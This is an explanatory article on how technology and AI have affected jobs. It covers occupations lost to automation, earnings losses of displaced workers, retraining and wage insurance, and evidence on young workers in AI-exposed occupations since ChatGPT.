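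Companies have often encouraged self-service because it saved them money. A cash machine transaction cost a bank about a quarter as much as a visit to a teller, and airlines offered bonus miles for booking online. A doctor or lawyer who sells advice by the hour doesn't have this reason to encourage clients to manage alone, although an insurer or a large employer might.

### The one occupation that automation eliminated

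Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 census that Bessen followed to 2010, elevator operator is the only one whose disappearance he attributes mainly to automation, according to Time. These cases might therefore make technology seem to eliminate whole occupations more often than it does.

Fox News reports that 32 other occupations disappeared because demand for them fell and five because their technology became obsolete. The World Economic Forum's *One. That's how many careers automation has eliminated* (2017) gives boardinghouse keepers as an example of lost demand and telegraph operators as an example of obsolescence.

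This count is good evidence that machines seldom take over every task in an occupation. It is much weaker evidence that workers are safe, because an occupation counts as surviving if anyone still does it. The United States had 5,160 telephone operators in 2018, 90% fewer than in 1999 but still enough to have kept the occupation off Bessen's list.

The result also depends on counting automation separately from obsolescence. New technology ended the telegraph operator's job, although nobody built a machine to do all of it. Streaming likewise made the video shop obsolete without automating the clerk's work. Counting every occupation that technology ended would raise the total from one to at least six, and might also add some of the 32 that lost their customers.

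### Testing the occupations said to be at risk

Michael Handel checked a list of predictions instead of looking for occupations that had disappeared. In a July 2022 study for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, he collected the occupations that four well-known works on automation had given as examples of jobs in danger from robots and AI. One of those works, a study by Frey and Michael Osborne, estimated that 47% of American jobs were at risk.

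Handel found usable figures for 27 occupations and divided them into two groups. The first had ten occupations that earlier computers had barely affected, such as truck drivers, translators and fast-food workers. The second had 17 that earlier computers had changed, including cashiers, programmers and travel ticket agents. He compared their growth before and after 2008, which is roughly when he thinks the modern AI industry began, and added the Bureau's projections for 2019 to 2029.

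| | Change, 1999–2009 | Change, 2008–2018 | Projected change, 2019–2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten occupations little affected by earlier computers | +10.4% | +13.9% | +5.8% |
| Seventeen affected by earlier computers | +7.1% | +2.7% | −1.8% |
| All American jobs | +10.5% | +6.6% | +3.7% |

The occupations threatened only by new technology grew twice as fast as employment overall. The number of translators rose by 49% between 2008 and 2018, even as machine translation improved enormously. According to American Medical Association figures that Handel used, the number of radiologists rose from about 28,400 in 2000 to 37,100 in 2019. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had made a very gloomy forecast for them in 2016.

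Most of the losses were among the 17 occupations that computers had already changed, 11 of which shrank between 2008 and 2018. Even in these occupations, AI was rarely the obvious cause. Telemarketing jobs fell by 51%, which the Bureau attributed mostly to "do not call" lists and caller ID, and programming jobs fell by 41%, which it linked mainly to offshoring.

Handel then asked how common steep declines are. Losing 47% of jobs over twenty years means losing about 27% each decade. Of the 669 occupations he could follow from 1999 to 2018, only 15% shrank by at least 25% per decade, and those occupations made up 9% of jobs in 1999. About half of all jobs were in occupations that grew or shrank by no more than 10% per decade.

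This is a fair test of whether mass displacement had begun by 2018, and it had not. But most employers made little use of AI when the period ended, four years before ChatGPT, so the study can't show what more capable systems would do. Frey and Osborne had estimated which jobs machines could take over. Employers may automate a job long after it becomes possible, or never, so slow change between 2008 and 2018 doesn't prove their list wrong.

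The study gives some reason to distrust the Bureau's forecasts for individual occupations too. The Bureau had projected that employment in the 27 occupations together would grow by 7.8% between 2008 and 2018, and it grew by 7.5%. But the Bureau had expected the number of programmers to fall by only 3%, and the number of ticket agents to grow by 8% when it fell by 21%. Unexpected growth in other occupations, especially among freight and stock handlers and fast-food workers, offset these errors. The Bureau's projections for tellers and travel agents were wrong in much the same way.

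### How fast the mix of occupations changes

Deming and colleagues measured change across the whole American labour market since 1880. They sorted jobs into about 20 broad groups, calculated each group's share of employment, and added up how much the shares rose or fell over a decade. They call the total "churn". For example, sales jobs fell from 10.8% of employment in 2012 to 9.1% in 2022, which adds 1.7 percentage points. Business jobs rose from 4.4% to 5.8%, which adds another 1.4. The measure counts each shift twice, because any share one group loses goes to other groups.

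The most turbulent period was 1940 to 1970. Farming's share of employment fell by more than 13 percentage points, and transport's fell from 15% to 8% as cars replaced railways. Churn was also high between 1880 and 1900, but it was much lower after 1970. The years from 1990 to 2017 were the calmest on record, although many people became anxious about robots during that time.

Clerical workers tended to be in more danger when churn was low. Churn was high in the decades after 1940, but office work was growing quickly, so many women who would once have been operators could become secretaries. Typists, travel agents and video clerks lost most of their jobs in the decades after 1990, when churn was low. Secretaries, typists and similar front-office staff fell from 5.8% of American employment in 1990 to 2.2% in 2024, a loss on a scale that can devastate an occupation while barely changing the national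 total.

Churn also excludes many of the relevant job changes, because the modern official classification puts operators, typists, secretaries, accounting clerks and tellers all in office and administrative support. If a typist became a secretary, or a teller became a customer service representative, churn would not change.

The period of low churn seems to have ended around 2019. Churn between 2010 and 2019 was among the lowest on record, but when Deming and colleagues extended the period to 2022, it was higher than in any period since the 1970s. Part of the increase may reflect the longer period, because occupations' shares of employment have more time to change in twelve years than in nine. Retail sales jobs fell from 7.5% of employment in 2013 to 5.7% in 2023, while professional and technical jobs grew.

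The economists suspect that technology contributed, particularly online shopping and the older kinds of AI that retailers use to predict demand. But in 2024 they thought it was too early to see any direct effect of ChatGPT. Deming told the Harvard Gazette that rising wages, a shortage of workers and the pandemic could also explain the decline in low-paid service jobs.

Churn measures the movement of jobs between existing groups, but new kinds of work also appear within those groups. David Autor and colleagues tracked the job titles that the census added from 1940 onwards. About 60% of jobs in 2018 were in occupations that did not exist in 1940, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Autor and colleagues also matched the new titles to patents, to separate inventions that replaced workers from inventions that made workers more productive. According to a summary by Deming and colleagues, factory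 jobs were more exposed to the first kind between 1940 and 1980, and office jobs to the second.

It is easy to read too much into the 60% figure. A new title can describe a more specialised version of an old job, and 78 years is long enough for almost the entire workforce to retire and be replaced. Autor and colleagues later estimated that a much smaller share of recent workers, 18%, held jobs that had appeared since 1970. Unless most of the new work arrived before 1970, the difference suggests that such estimates depend heavily on what researchers count as new.

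### Why the famous cases are unusual

The six cases are far from typical of the occupations Handel followed. Four of the six (operators, typists, travel agents and video rental workers) lost jobs at a rate of more than 25% a decade in the early twenty-first century, compared with about one in seven of Handel's occupations. Tellers and accounting clerks did not decline that fast, and the number of tellers changed little between 2002 and 2016.

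We should expect this, given how people choose examples. Operators and video clerks became famous because so many of their jobs disappeared. Tellers became famous because people expected the cash machine to eliminate their jobs, and for a long time it did not. Economists picked out accounting clerks because they contrasted sharply with inventory clerks. An occupation that shrinks by 5% a decade while its software slowly improves attracts little attention, although far more people work in occupations like that.

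Cases chosen for their outcomes can't be used to work out how often a new technology destroys an occupation. Suppose 100 occupations adopt a new machine, and 10 collapse while 90 change only slightly. If writers remember eight of the collapses and two of the others, their examples will suggest a collapse rate of 80%, when the true rate is 10%. The cases can still show how a collapse happens, but to estimate the rate, a researcher has to choose the occupations before knowing the result, as Handel tried to do.

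How well known a job loss is doesn't reliably indicate its size either. Few people talk about data entry keyers or computer operators, but in Handel's figures, data entry keyers lost 345,000 jobs between 1999 and 2018, the most of any occupation. Computer operators declined by 82%, slightly more than typists.

The lesson drawn from a case depends as much on the date chosen as on the occupation. Bank tellers became a reassuring example just as their jobs began to disappear. Teller employment had been falling for more than a decade by August 2026, when Schickling (2026), in *Vanguard Chief Economist*, still used cash machines and tellers to answer predictions that AI will permanently eliminate jobs.

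## What displaced workers lost

The employment total falls by the same amount whether a typist retired in 1995 or lost her job that year and never worked again. Studies that follow the same people over time can distinguish the two cases.

A worker's loss is the difference between what she earned and what she would have earned without the technology. Nobody can observe the latter, so researchers estimate it from similar people, and the result depends on whom they choose. Comparing a dismissed typist with someone who never lost a job gives the full loss from dismissal. Comparing her with someone dismissed from a stable occupation gives only the extra loss from having been a typist. Researchers can also compare everyone who was once a typist, dismissed or not, with similar people in other occupations, which gives the average loss from the occupation's decline. None of these comparisons includes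 people who would have become typists later if the occupation hadn't declined.

### Americans who lost jobs to technology

In April 2026, Pierfrancesco Mei and Jessica Rindels, economists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, published estimates of what displaced workers in the United States had lost. They used surveys that had followed more than 20,000 people, some born in the 1950s and 1960s and others in the 1980s. For each decade since 1980, they identified the occupations where technology had reduced employment most, then studied people who had lost jobs in those occupations.

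*Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the ‘scarring’ effects* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that workers displaced from occupations that technology was shrinking took about a month longer to find a new job than people displaced from more stable occupations. Their loss of earnings on returning to work was also more than 3% larger. Over the ten years after losing their jobs, their real earnings grew nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who had never been displaced, and 5 points less than those of other displaced workers. Roughly half of the ten-year shortfall was therefore associated with losing any job, and the rest with losing one in a shrinking occupation.

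Wallace, in *Losing your job to AI doesn’t just lead to unemployment*, describes the 10 points as a gap in the level of earnings, but the bank describes them as a gap in earnings growth. If earnings grew by 30% for people who kept their jobs and 20% for displaced workers, the displaced workers would end up about 8% behind.

Younger, college-educated and urban workers lost about half as much over the decade as other workers displaced by technology, because they changed occupations more readily and moved into more analytical work. But people who lost jobs between the ages of 25 and 35 accumulated less wealth than those who kept theirs, largely because they bought homes later. They were also less likely to be married at any given age.

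Recessions made the losses worse. When people lost a job to technology during a recession, the gap between their time unemployed and that of other displaced workers was about three weeks wider than in better times. Their risks of becoming unemployed again and of leaving the labour force each rose by a further five percentage points.

This is a Goldman research note, not an academic paper, and the bank also forecasts how many workers AI will displace. Only some of the 20,000 people lost a job, and fewer lost one in an occupation hit by technology, so the results for particular ages or for recessions are probably based on small groups. Employers may also have dismissed workers whose earnings would have grown slowly anyway.

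The economist Sarah Bana compared Americans displaced from different occupations in the same state and year. Those from shrinking occupations were out of work significantly longer and earned less once they found a job.

### When the job survives but its requirements change

Technology can increase the earnings people lose after losing a job, even if their occupation isn't shrinking. In *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss* (2023), Braxton and Taska used online job advertisements to measure how quickly employers in each American occupation had started asking for computer or software skills. They combined this with a government survey of people who had lost jobs in the previous three years because their workplace closed, their position disappeared or there was too little work. They estimate that technological change accounts for 45% of the fall in earnings after job loss.

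The article's supplement, Braxton and Taska (2022), *Online Appendix*, gives more detail on 6,742 displaced workers who had found new jobs. When software requirements had grown one standard deviation more in one occupation than in another, workers displaced from the first lost about 3.4% more of their earnings. One standard deviation is roughly the gap between an average occupation and one that changed faster than five in six others. Workers from the faster-changing occupation were also 14.6 percentage points more likely to move to a lower-paying one, a large difference given that about a third of the whole sample did so.

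Unlike the Goldman economists, Braxton and Taska found no increase in the time people spent unemployed. The extra loss of earnings was also almost identical for workers aged 25 to 44 and those aged 45 to 65, and for workers with more and less education.

The two studies may disagree because they measure different things. Software requirements grew especially fast in fields such as engineering and business, and occupations where these requirements grew faster were no more likely to shrink. Displaced workers could probably still find openings in those occupations, though not always ones they qualified for. The Goldman economists selected occupations that had lost many jobs, so workers displaced from them had fewer openings to apply for.

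The survey covers only the first three years after a job loss, so it can't show whether earnings later recovered. Using newspaper advertisements from 1982 to 2000, when personal computers were spreading through offices, Braxton and Taska again found larger earnings losses in occupations where computer requirements had grown faster. The difference was smaller, about 1.3% per standard deviation.

### How workers end up in worse jobs

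Occupational downgrading means moving to work that pays less or uses less skill after losing a job. For example, a bookkeeper may have outdated skills but keep her pay because her employer still uses an old accounting system and she knows the firm's customers and procedures. If the firm closes, she has to look for work among employers who want bookkeepers who know the new software. She can learn it, or she can take a job that needs only her existing skills, such as a lower-paid receptionist job. The technology has been reducing the value of her skills for years, but her pay falls only when she has to find another job.

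Braxton and Taska's results fit this account. Among people who changed occupations, nearly 80% of those who left the fastest-changing occupations moved to one with lower computer requirements, compared with about 30% of those who left the slowest-changing ones. The extra loss was similar for people who found work within seven weeks and people who took longer. This suggests that their skills had fallen behind before they lost their jobs.

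Outdated skills explain only part of what workers lose when they lose a job. In *Sources of displaced workers' long-term earnings losses*, Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury (2018) found that most of the long-term earnings loss among people displaced in the Great Recession came from lower hourly wages, which recovered slowly if at all. Only 11% came from losing an employer that paid unusually well. They attribute much of the rest to the loss of specific skills or of a job that suited the worker particularly well, and workers can lose either without any new technology.

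Changing occupation helps less when the obvious alternatives are declining too, and automation tends to affect similar occupations together. Typists, for example, found that secretarial work also began to shrink. *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (2025) uses a model of how workers move between occupations to estimate that people in jobs hit by automation recover only about 20% of their wage loss by changing occupation.

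A teller who earned the 2025 median of $43,030, lost her job and then followed Goldman's averages would lose about $3,600 in pay from the extra month without work. Other displaced workers' pay barely fell when they found new jobs, according to Wallace, so a drop 3 percentage points larger than theirs would cut her pay by about $1,300 a year.

Suppose her pay would otherwise have grown by 10% after inflation over the next decade, to about $47,300. With 10 points less growth, she still earns $43,030 after ten years, $4,300 a year less. If the gap widens evenly from $1,300 to $4,300, she loses about $28,000 over the decade, or $31,600 with the extra month, which is about 7% of ten years' pay at her old salary. This total leaves out the time that any displaced worker spends looking for a job. The median search in Braxton and Taska's sample took seven weeks, which would cost her another $5,800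 before any unemployment benefits.

An average like this combines people who moved to lower-paid jobs with people who didn't. If the teller became a customer service representative at the median pay of $44,770, she would take no pay cut. If the best job she could find paid $35,000, she would lose about $8,000 a year.

### Everyone in a declining occupation

Many people in a shrinking occupation never lose a job because of it. *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (Edin, Evans and colleagues, 2022) therefore covers everyone who had worked in such occupations, using Swedish government records. It adds up the earnings from 1986 to 2013 of about 877,000 people who were employed and aged 25 to 36 in 1985.

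In the study, an occupation counted as declining if its employment in the United States had fallen by more than 25% since the mid-1980s. American data were used because they separated small occupations such as typists from larger ones such as secretaries, and Swedish employment had followed a similar pattern. The declining occupations employed 13% of Swedish workers in 1985. They included typists and office telephone operators, but also machine fitters and seamstresses.

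People in these occupations had less education than other workers, and the men had scored lower on ability tests when they enlisted in the military, so they might have earned less over their careers even if their occupations had thrived. Once the economists adjusted for education, 1985 earnings, age, sex and county, the differences in test scores largely disappeared. The table shows the effects of being in a declining occupation after these adjustments.

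| Outcome | Compared with similar people | Compared with similar people in similar occupations and industries |
|---|---|---|
| Total earnings, 1986–2013 | about −5% | about −2% |
| Time in work, 1986–2013 | −2% (about six months) | −1% (about two months) |
| Chance of still being in the 1985 occupation in 2013 | −11 points | −4.5 points |

The last column compares workers more fairly, but the occupations it compares also differed less in how much they declined. The true average loss could be smaller than either estimate, because technology probably raised earnings in the occupations that weren't declining. It could also be larger, because former typists may have crowded into similar jobs and held down pay there. When the economists left out the groups of occupations where this was most likely, the estimated loss rose slightly, to between 3 and 6% of earnings.

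The lowest-paid third of workers in each declining occupation lost more, about 8 to 11% of their earnings. They also lost more than a year of employment over the period and spent about 20% more time unemployed than was typical. This is surprising in that the best typists seem to have the most to lose, since a first-rate typist may be only an average cashier. Edin and colleagues suggest that people who earn little in one occupation also take longer to find work in another.

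### Why the Swedish losses are smaller

The Swedish figures are averages over people who lost their jobs and people who did not. Suppose 20 of 100 typists are dismissed and lose 15% of their career earnings, while the other 80 lose 1%. The average loss is 3.8%, within the Swedish range, although a fifth of the typists lose about four times the average. The Swedish and American estimates could therefore both be right.

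The occupations also declined slowly, so part of the decline could have come from attrition, and some workers moved directly from one job to another. In the stricter comparison, no loss of earnings appeared in the first five to ten years. A factory closure, by contrast, puts many people out of work at once, and they compete for the same local jobs just as nearby businesses lose customers.

Sweden's strong unions and generous spending on retraining may have helped too, but they probably don't explain everything. In an earlier version of the study, the economists found similarly modest average losses in American data, though with less precision. Even in Sweden, the losses grew during the recessions of the early 1990s and late 2000s. Edin and colleagues warn that a faster decline could cost workers more, especially highly trained professionals whose skills have little use in other occupations.

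### Does retraining help?

In Goldman's data, displaced workers who took vocational or technical training within three years had about two percentage points more wage growth over the next decade. They were also 10 points less likely to become unemployed again. But people who sign up for training may be more ambitious or have more savings than those who don't, so training may not have caused the whole difference.

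Most people who use the main American programme for jobseekers, set up under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, get help with their job search but no training. Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, analysed more than 23 million of its records from 2017 to 2023 and found that only about 5% of participants received training. Among participants with sufficiently complete records, 45% returned to the same industry and 27% to the same occupation. Most of the others moved to work that was about as routine, so the programme seldom made participants less vulnerable to automation.

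Participants' wages often rose after the programme, but 84% of them were unemployed when they joined, and some would have recovered without help. The analysis also leaves out people who had no job afterwards, which makes the results look better than they were. Jacobs and Canedy review earlier evaluations, including randomised trials that found no statistically significant gains in employment or earnings.

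About 200,000 people a year receive training vouchers, at a total cost of $500 million, or about $2,500 each. That is unlikely to be enough to retrain a bank teller as an accountant. About 40% of trainees prepare for low-paid jobs such as nursing assistant. Apprenticeships had the best results, but they made up only 2% of the training in 2023–24.

In *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic about the same programme. They compared people who received training with similar people who received only help with their job search. Among workers from occupations highly exposed to AI, training raised earnings by about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 and by $3,000 a quarter in 2022–2024. They attribute the increase mainly to workers moving into less exposed occupations.

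These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Jacobs and Canedy describe everyone in the programme, while Hyman, Lahey and colleagues study the few who were trained. A gain of $3,000 a quarter, or $12,000 a year, would more than cover the $8,000 annual pay cut in the teller example. But matching people on their records can't remove differences in motivation, and employers were unusually short of workers for part of 2022–2024, which may have made it easier to get hired with new skills.

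### Insuring wages instead

Wage insurance pays a displaced worker part of the difference if her new job pays less than her old one. An American programme for people who lost jobs because of international trade offered workers aged 50 or over up to half of the difference for up to two years. If the teller with the $35,000 job had qualified, she could have received about $4,000 a year.

Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, used data on 76,500 workers to compare people who lost their jobs just before turning 50 with people who lost them just after, when they were old enough to qualify for wage insurance. Access to disability benefits also changes at 50, so they subtracted the change at that age among workers whose firms had applied to the programme that provided the insurance and been turned down. Eligibility for wage insurance raised the chance of being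 employed by 8 to 17 percentage points over the first two years, but the effect disappeared after four. Over those four years, eligible workers earned over $18,000 more, not counting the insurance payments, a gain of about a quarter over the $68,630 average for workers just too young to qualify.

Wage insurance does not prevent occupational downgrading, and in theory could encourage it by making low-paid jobs more attractive. But Hyman and colleagues found no sign that eligible workers accepted lower wages. They earned more mainly because they returned to work about three months sooner. The government gained more from higher tax revenue and lower spending on unemployment benefits than it spent on the insurance.

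The results apply most directly to workers of about 50 who lost jobs to trade. Each worker might gain less from a much larger programme, because more people would be looking for the same jobs. Trials abroad had weaker results, perhaps because of their rules. A Canadian scheme covered 75% of the difference in pay but required people to find a full-time job within 26 weeks, and many couldn't. In Germany, workers had to apply before starting the new job, and few took part.

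There is less evidence on whether wage insurance works better than retraining. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021) uses data from Virginia and finds that the trade programme's insurance and training may have similar long-run effects on employment and earnings.

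## What has happened to white-collar jobs since ChatGPT

White-collar employment in the United States did not collapse in the four years after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. But employers have been hiring fewer people in their early twenties for office jobs that AI can partly do, and customer service, one of the largest occupations, is shrinking quickly. Economists disagree about how much of this is due to AI.

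### Eighteen occupations to watch

In November 2024, the Bureau of Labor Statistics listed 18 occupations, covering about 10 million jobs, where it saw good reason to expect an effect from AI. They include customer service representatives, procurement clerks, sales engineers and four kinds of secretary. According to the Daily Herald's *US is starting to see heavy job losses*, employment in the 18 occupations fell by 0.2% between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8%. Without medical secretaries, whose numbers are growing with healthcare, employment in the other 17 fell by 1.6%, as it had the year before.

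Customer service accounts for most of that fall. The number of representatives dropped by 130,180, or 4.8%, in one year. A 1.6% fall across the 17 occupations is roughly 150,000 jobs, so the other 16 together lost about 20,000, or 0.3%.

Some smaller occupations on the list have shrunk much more since May 2022, the last count before ChatGPT. Employment fell by 26.2% among credit authorizers and clerks, 20.8% among broadcast announcers and 13.2% among sales engineers. AI is not the only plausible reason, since credit clerks probably have fewer applications to process when interest rates are high. The Bureau described the list as examples, not a definitive count of the jobs AI will affect.

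### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most detailed evidence comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed, from January 2021 to June 2026, 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees at firms that use ADP, the largest American payroll company. It sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, an estimate of how much of their work AI could do or speed up.

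Across all ages, employment in the most exposed group grew by about 4% between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with about 6% for the whole sample. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that AI has not caused widespread job losses.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the two most exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025. About half of the gap comes from growth in less exposed jobs, so it does not mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs. Over the same period, employment of workers aged 35 to 49 in those same two groups grew by about 10%.

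The losses also depend on how people use AI. Anthropic classifies conversations with its chatbot Claude by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with Claude. Where handing over tasks was one standard deviation more common, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for workers aged 22 to 25, but less than one point different for workers aged 50 and over. This pattern is some of the best evidence that AI is involved, because a general slump would not obviously produce it.

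In *Young workers' employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, Atkinson and Yamco of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas found a smaller decline in a government survey of households. The share of employed 20- to 24-year-olds working in the most exposed third of American jobs fell from 16.4% in November 2022 to 15.5% in September 2025, a relative decline of about 5%. Even if each lost job had left someone unemployed, the national unemployment rate would have risen by only 0.1 percentage points.

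More recent payroll figures show the decline continuing. Richardson's *Canaries Dashboard* reports that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed jobs fell by 3% in the year to July 2026. July was the 34th month in a row of year-on-year decline. Employment in these jobs across all ages grew by 0.1%.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which publishes these figures with ADP, also breaks them down by sex. In its October 2026 update, the number of young women in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 5.4% over the past year, and the number of young men by 3.1%. But young women's employment had also fallen by 3.6% in the least exposed jobs, while young men's had grown by 1.1%, so something other than AI is probably also reducing young women's employment.

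### Hiring, layoffs and pay

Both the payroll study and the Dallas study attribute the decline to fewer hires. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the rate at which young workers left their jobs had fallen since 2022, by at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. If employers were dismissing young workers to replace them with AI, that rate should have risen.

In the Dallas data, young people's chance of finding a highly exposed job within a month of first entering the labour market fell by more than 3 percentage points from November 2023. Young people already in exposed jobs were no more likely than before to become unemployed. So far, the loss has fallen mostly on entrants, as it did on many would-be telephone operators in the 1930s.

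Unemployment figures can miss this kind of loss. The household survey records an unemployed person's last occupation, not the one they want. A computer science graduate who never finds work as a programmer and loses a job in a café counts as an unemployed café worker.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2026 Californian study that found suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among graduates in exposed jobs. American employers announced 300,749 job cuts in the first four months of 2026, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. Technology companies were cutting staff while spending more on AI, and some may have cut jobs to help pay for it, whether or not AI could do the work.

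Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay trends between jobs more and less exposed to AI, and no clear relation between exposure and young recruits' starting pay. However, their figures leave out bonuses and shares, which make up a larger part of pay in many exposed jobs.

Autor and Thompson's account of expertise predicts that pay will rise if AI removes the easier tasks in a job and fall if it removes the harder ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the two effects may be cancelling each other out, or that wages are slow to adjust. The Dallas Fed found rising wages in occupations exposed to AI where experience is especially valuable, which fits the idea that AI does more of a beginner's work than an expert's.

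### Did the decline start before ChatGPT?

*Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a Chicago Fed working paper, found that jobs exposed to AI did well between 2019 and 2024. Occupations where Microsoft's Copilot chatbot was most useful, based on a measure of how well it performs different kinds of work, gained jobs and had rising wages. This is weak evidence about AI's effect, because growth before ChatGPT could hide a later decline. The figures also combine all ages, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found growth when all ages were combined.

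*Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026), on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, poses a more serious challenge. It compares online job advertisements for more and less exposed occupations. Advertisements for exposed jobs began falling behind before 2022, and the gap stopped growing after 2023. If AI had caused the decline, the two groups should have moved together until late 2022 and then separated. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, also find that the decline began before ChatGPT's release.

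These findings conflict with the payroll data less than they seem to, because job advertisements measure hiring, while payrolls measure how many people have jobs. Suppose a company employs 100 people aged 22 to 25. Each year 40% of them quit or turn 26, and it hires 40 more. If it cuts hiring once, to 32 a year, its young workforce keeps shrinking for years, to 92 after one year, 87 after two and 84 after three, until it levels off at 80.

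A stable gap in job advertisements therefore doesn't rule out a growing loss of jobs. The same reasoning also weakens one of Brynjolfsson and colleagues' arguments. They point out that young workers kept falling behind long after interest rates had peaked, but some of that decline could be a delayed effect of hiring cuts that began before ChatGPT.

The delay should be almost over, because everyone who was between 22 and 25 in June 2022 had left the age group by June 2026. If young workers in exposed jobs keep falling further behind in 2027, employers will probably have cut hiring again. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that the difference in young workers' hiring rates appeared after 2022, which fits AI's timing better than the advertisements do.

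The New York Fed economists also found that advertisements for junior and senior jobs in exposed occupations moved roughly in parallel. A general hiring slowdown in those occupations could still explain losses only among the young, even if AI were no better at junior work than at senior work. If a firm cuts all its hiring by a fifth, its experienced staff keep their jobs, but fewer recent graduates find a first one.

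Goldman Sachs economists found a clearer link between exposure and job openings. In May 2026, exposed office occupations had about 450,000 fewer openings than in 2019, according to the Miami Herald's *Goldman Sachs says AI job-loss fears are overblown*. An occupation one standard deviation more exposed to replacement by AI had 12% fewer openings relative to its 2019 average. The economists thought openings could disappear without a large rise in unemployment because many of these occupations had been short of workers, but they expected the next stage to be harder.

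### Danish workplaces with and without chatbots

Exposure measures whether AI could affect a job, not whether an employer uses it. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) therefore asked 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces whether they used chatbots and what their employers did to encourage it. The survey took place in late 2024 and covered 11 highly exposed occupations, including accounting, software development and customer support. The economists then linked the workers' answers to official records of pay and hours.

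Where employers encouraged chatbot use, provided a company chatbot and offered training, 93% of workers had tried one at work and 28% used one every day. But workers who adopted chatbots had the same average earnings and hours as similar workers who did not. The estimates rule out average effects larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's release. Daily users did no better or worse, and none of the 11 occupations studied showed a significant effect.

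Young workers' employment in occupations exposed to AI also declined in Denmark, but it declined no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at workplaces that did not. This is the strongest evidence that something other than AI caused the early decline.

A comparison between workplaces can still miss some effects. A firm that hasn't yet adopted AI might stop hiring graduates because it expects AI to do their work next year. An advertising agency that uses AI might take clients from one that doesn't, causing the second agency to stop hiring. Firms that adopt AI may also be growing faster for other reasons, which could hide losses. The records end in December 2024, so they don't cover the more capable systems that came later.

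Jobs had begun to change without affecting average pay. About 17% of chatbot users at workplaces that promoted the technology had taken on new tasks because of it, such as checking AI's output. Users were also more likely to have changed occupation, and the earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers. But these workers were too few to raise average pay, and they may have been unusually ambitious to begin with.

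### Interest rates, over-hiring and offshoring

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT. More expensive borrowing usually leads companies to hire less. But the occupations most exposed to AI seem less sensitive to interest rates, on average, than others. Construction, for example, is very sensitive but has little AI exposure. However, the estimates of sensitivity predate 2020 and don't treat young workers separately, as the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) acknowledges.

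The table shows how Brynjolfsson and colleagues' result changes when they allow for other differences between occupations. It covers workers aged 22 to 25 at firms that ADP has followed since 2018. The gap is the difference in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations from November 2022 to June 2026.

| Other differences allowed for | Gap (percentage points) | Standard error |
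|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of graduates | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | 5.7 |

Adjusting for education makes by far the most difference, halving the gap. With all three factors included, the remaining gap could be due to chance. One interpretation is that graduates in general have had a bad few years, perhaps because the pandemic disrupted their education. Another is that AI is best at the kind of written knowledge that universities teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect from the estimate. The payroll data can't show which is right.

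Over-hiring during the pandemic is unlikely to be the only cause of the decline in the most exposed occupations. Many companies, especially in technology, recruited heavily during the pandemic and then slowed down. Among young workers, the most exposed occupations gained about 13 percentage points on the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020. They had lost that gain by November 2022, so the decline should have stopped around then if companies were only correcting earlier over-hiring. Instead, these occupations have since fallen about 17 points below where they started. Removing technology firms or computer occupations from the data also changes the result very little.

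Offshoring is much harder to rule out. ADP's records cover American workers, so a job that moved to Manila looks the same as one replaced by a chatbot. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested for offshoring indirectly and found that young workers also did worse in exposed jobs that people can't do from home, which would be hard to send abroad.

That test is weaker than it looks because these jobs include bank tellers, file clerks and bookkeeping clerks, three occupations that older technologies were shrinking well before ChatGPT. Offshoring probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, but it could be an important cause in software and call centres.

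Remote work may also matter because beginners learn less when their colleagues are at home. Lambert and Schindler (2026) found that controlling for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to repeat the analysis with payroll data and still found a link. They suspect the results differ because Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements.

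### Why exposure measures disagree

These studies differ in what they count as an exposed job. BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* compares five measures. Three, from research teams led by Felten, Eloundou and Eisfeldt, estimate what AI could do. The other two, from Anthropic and Microsoft, draw on records of how people use chatbots.

| Measure | What it counts | Who or what judged it |
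|---|---|---|
| Felten | Whether ten uses of AI relate to the abilities a job requires | Survey respondents |
| Eloundou | Whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes | Experts and GPT-4 |
| Eisfeldt | The same as Eloundou | GPT-3.5 |
| Anthropic | Tasks people use Claude for at work, with more weight on automation | Claude |
| Microsoft | Activities people use Copilot for, and how well it does them | Several GPT models |

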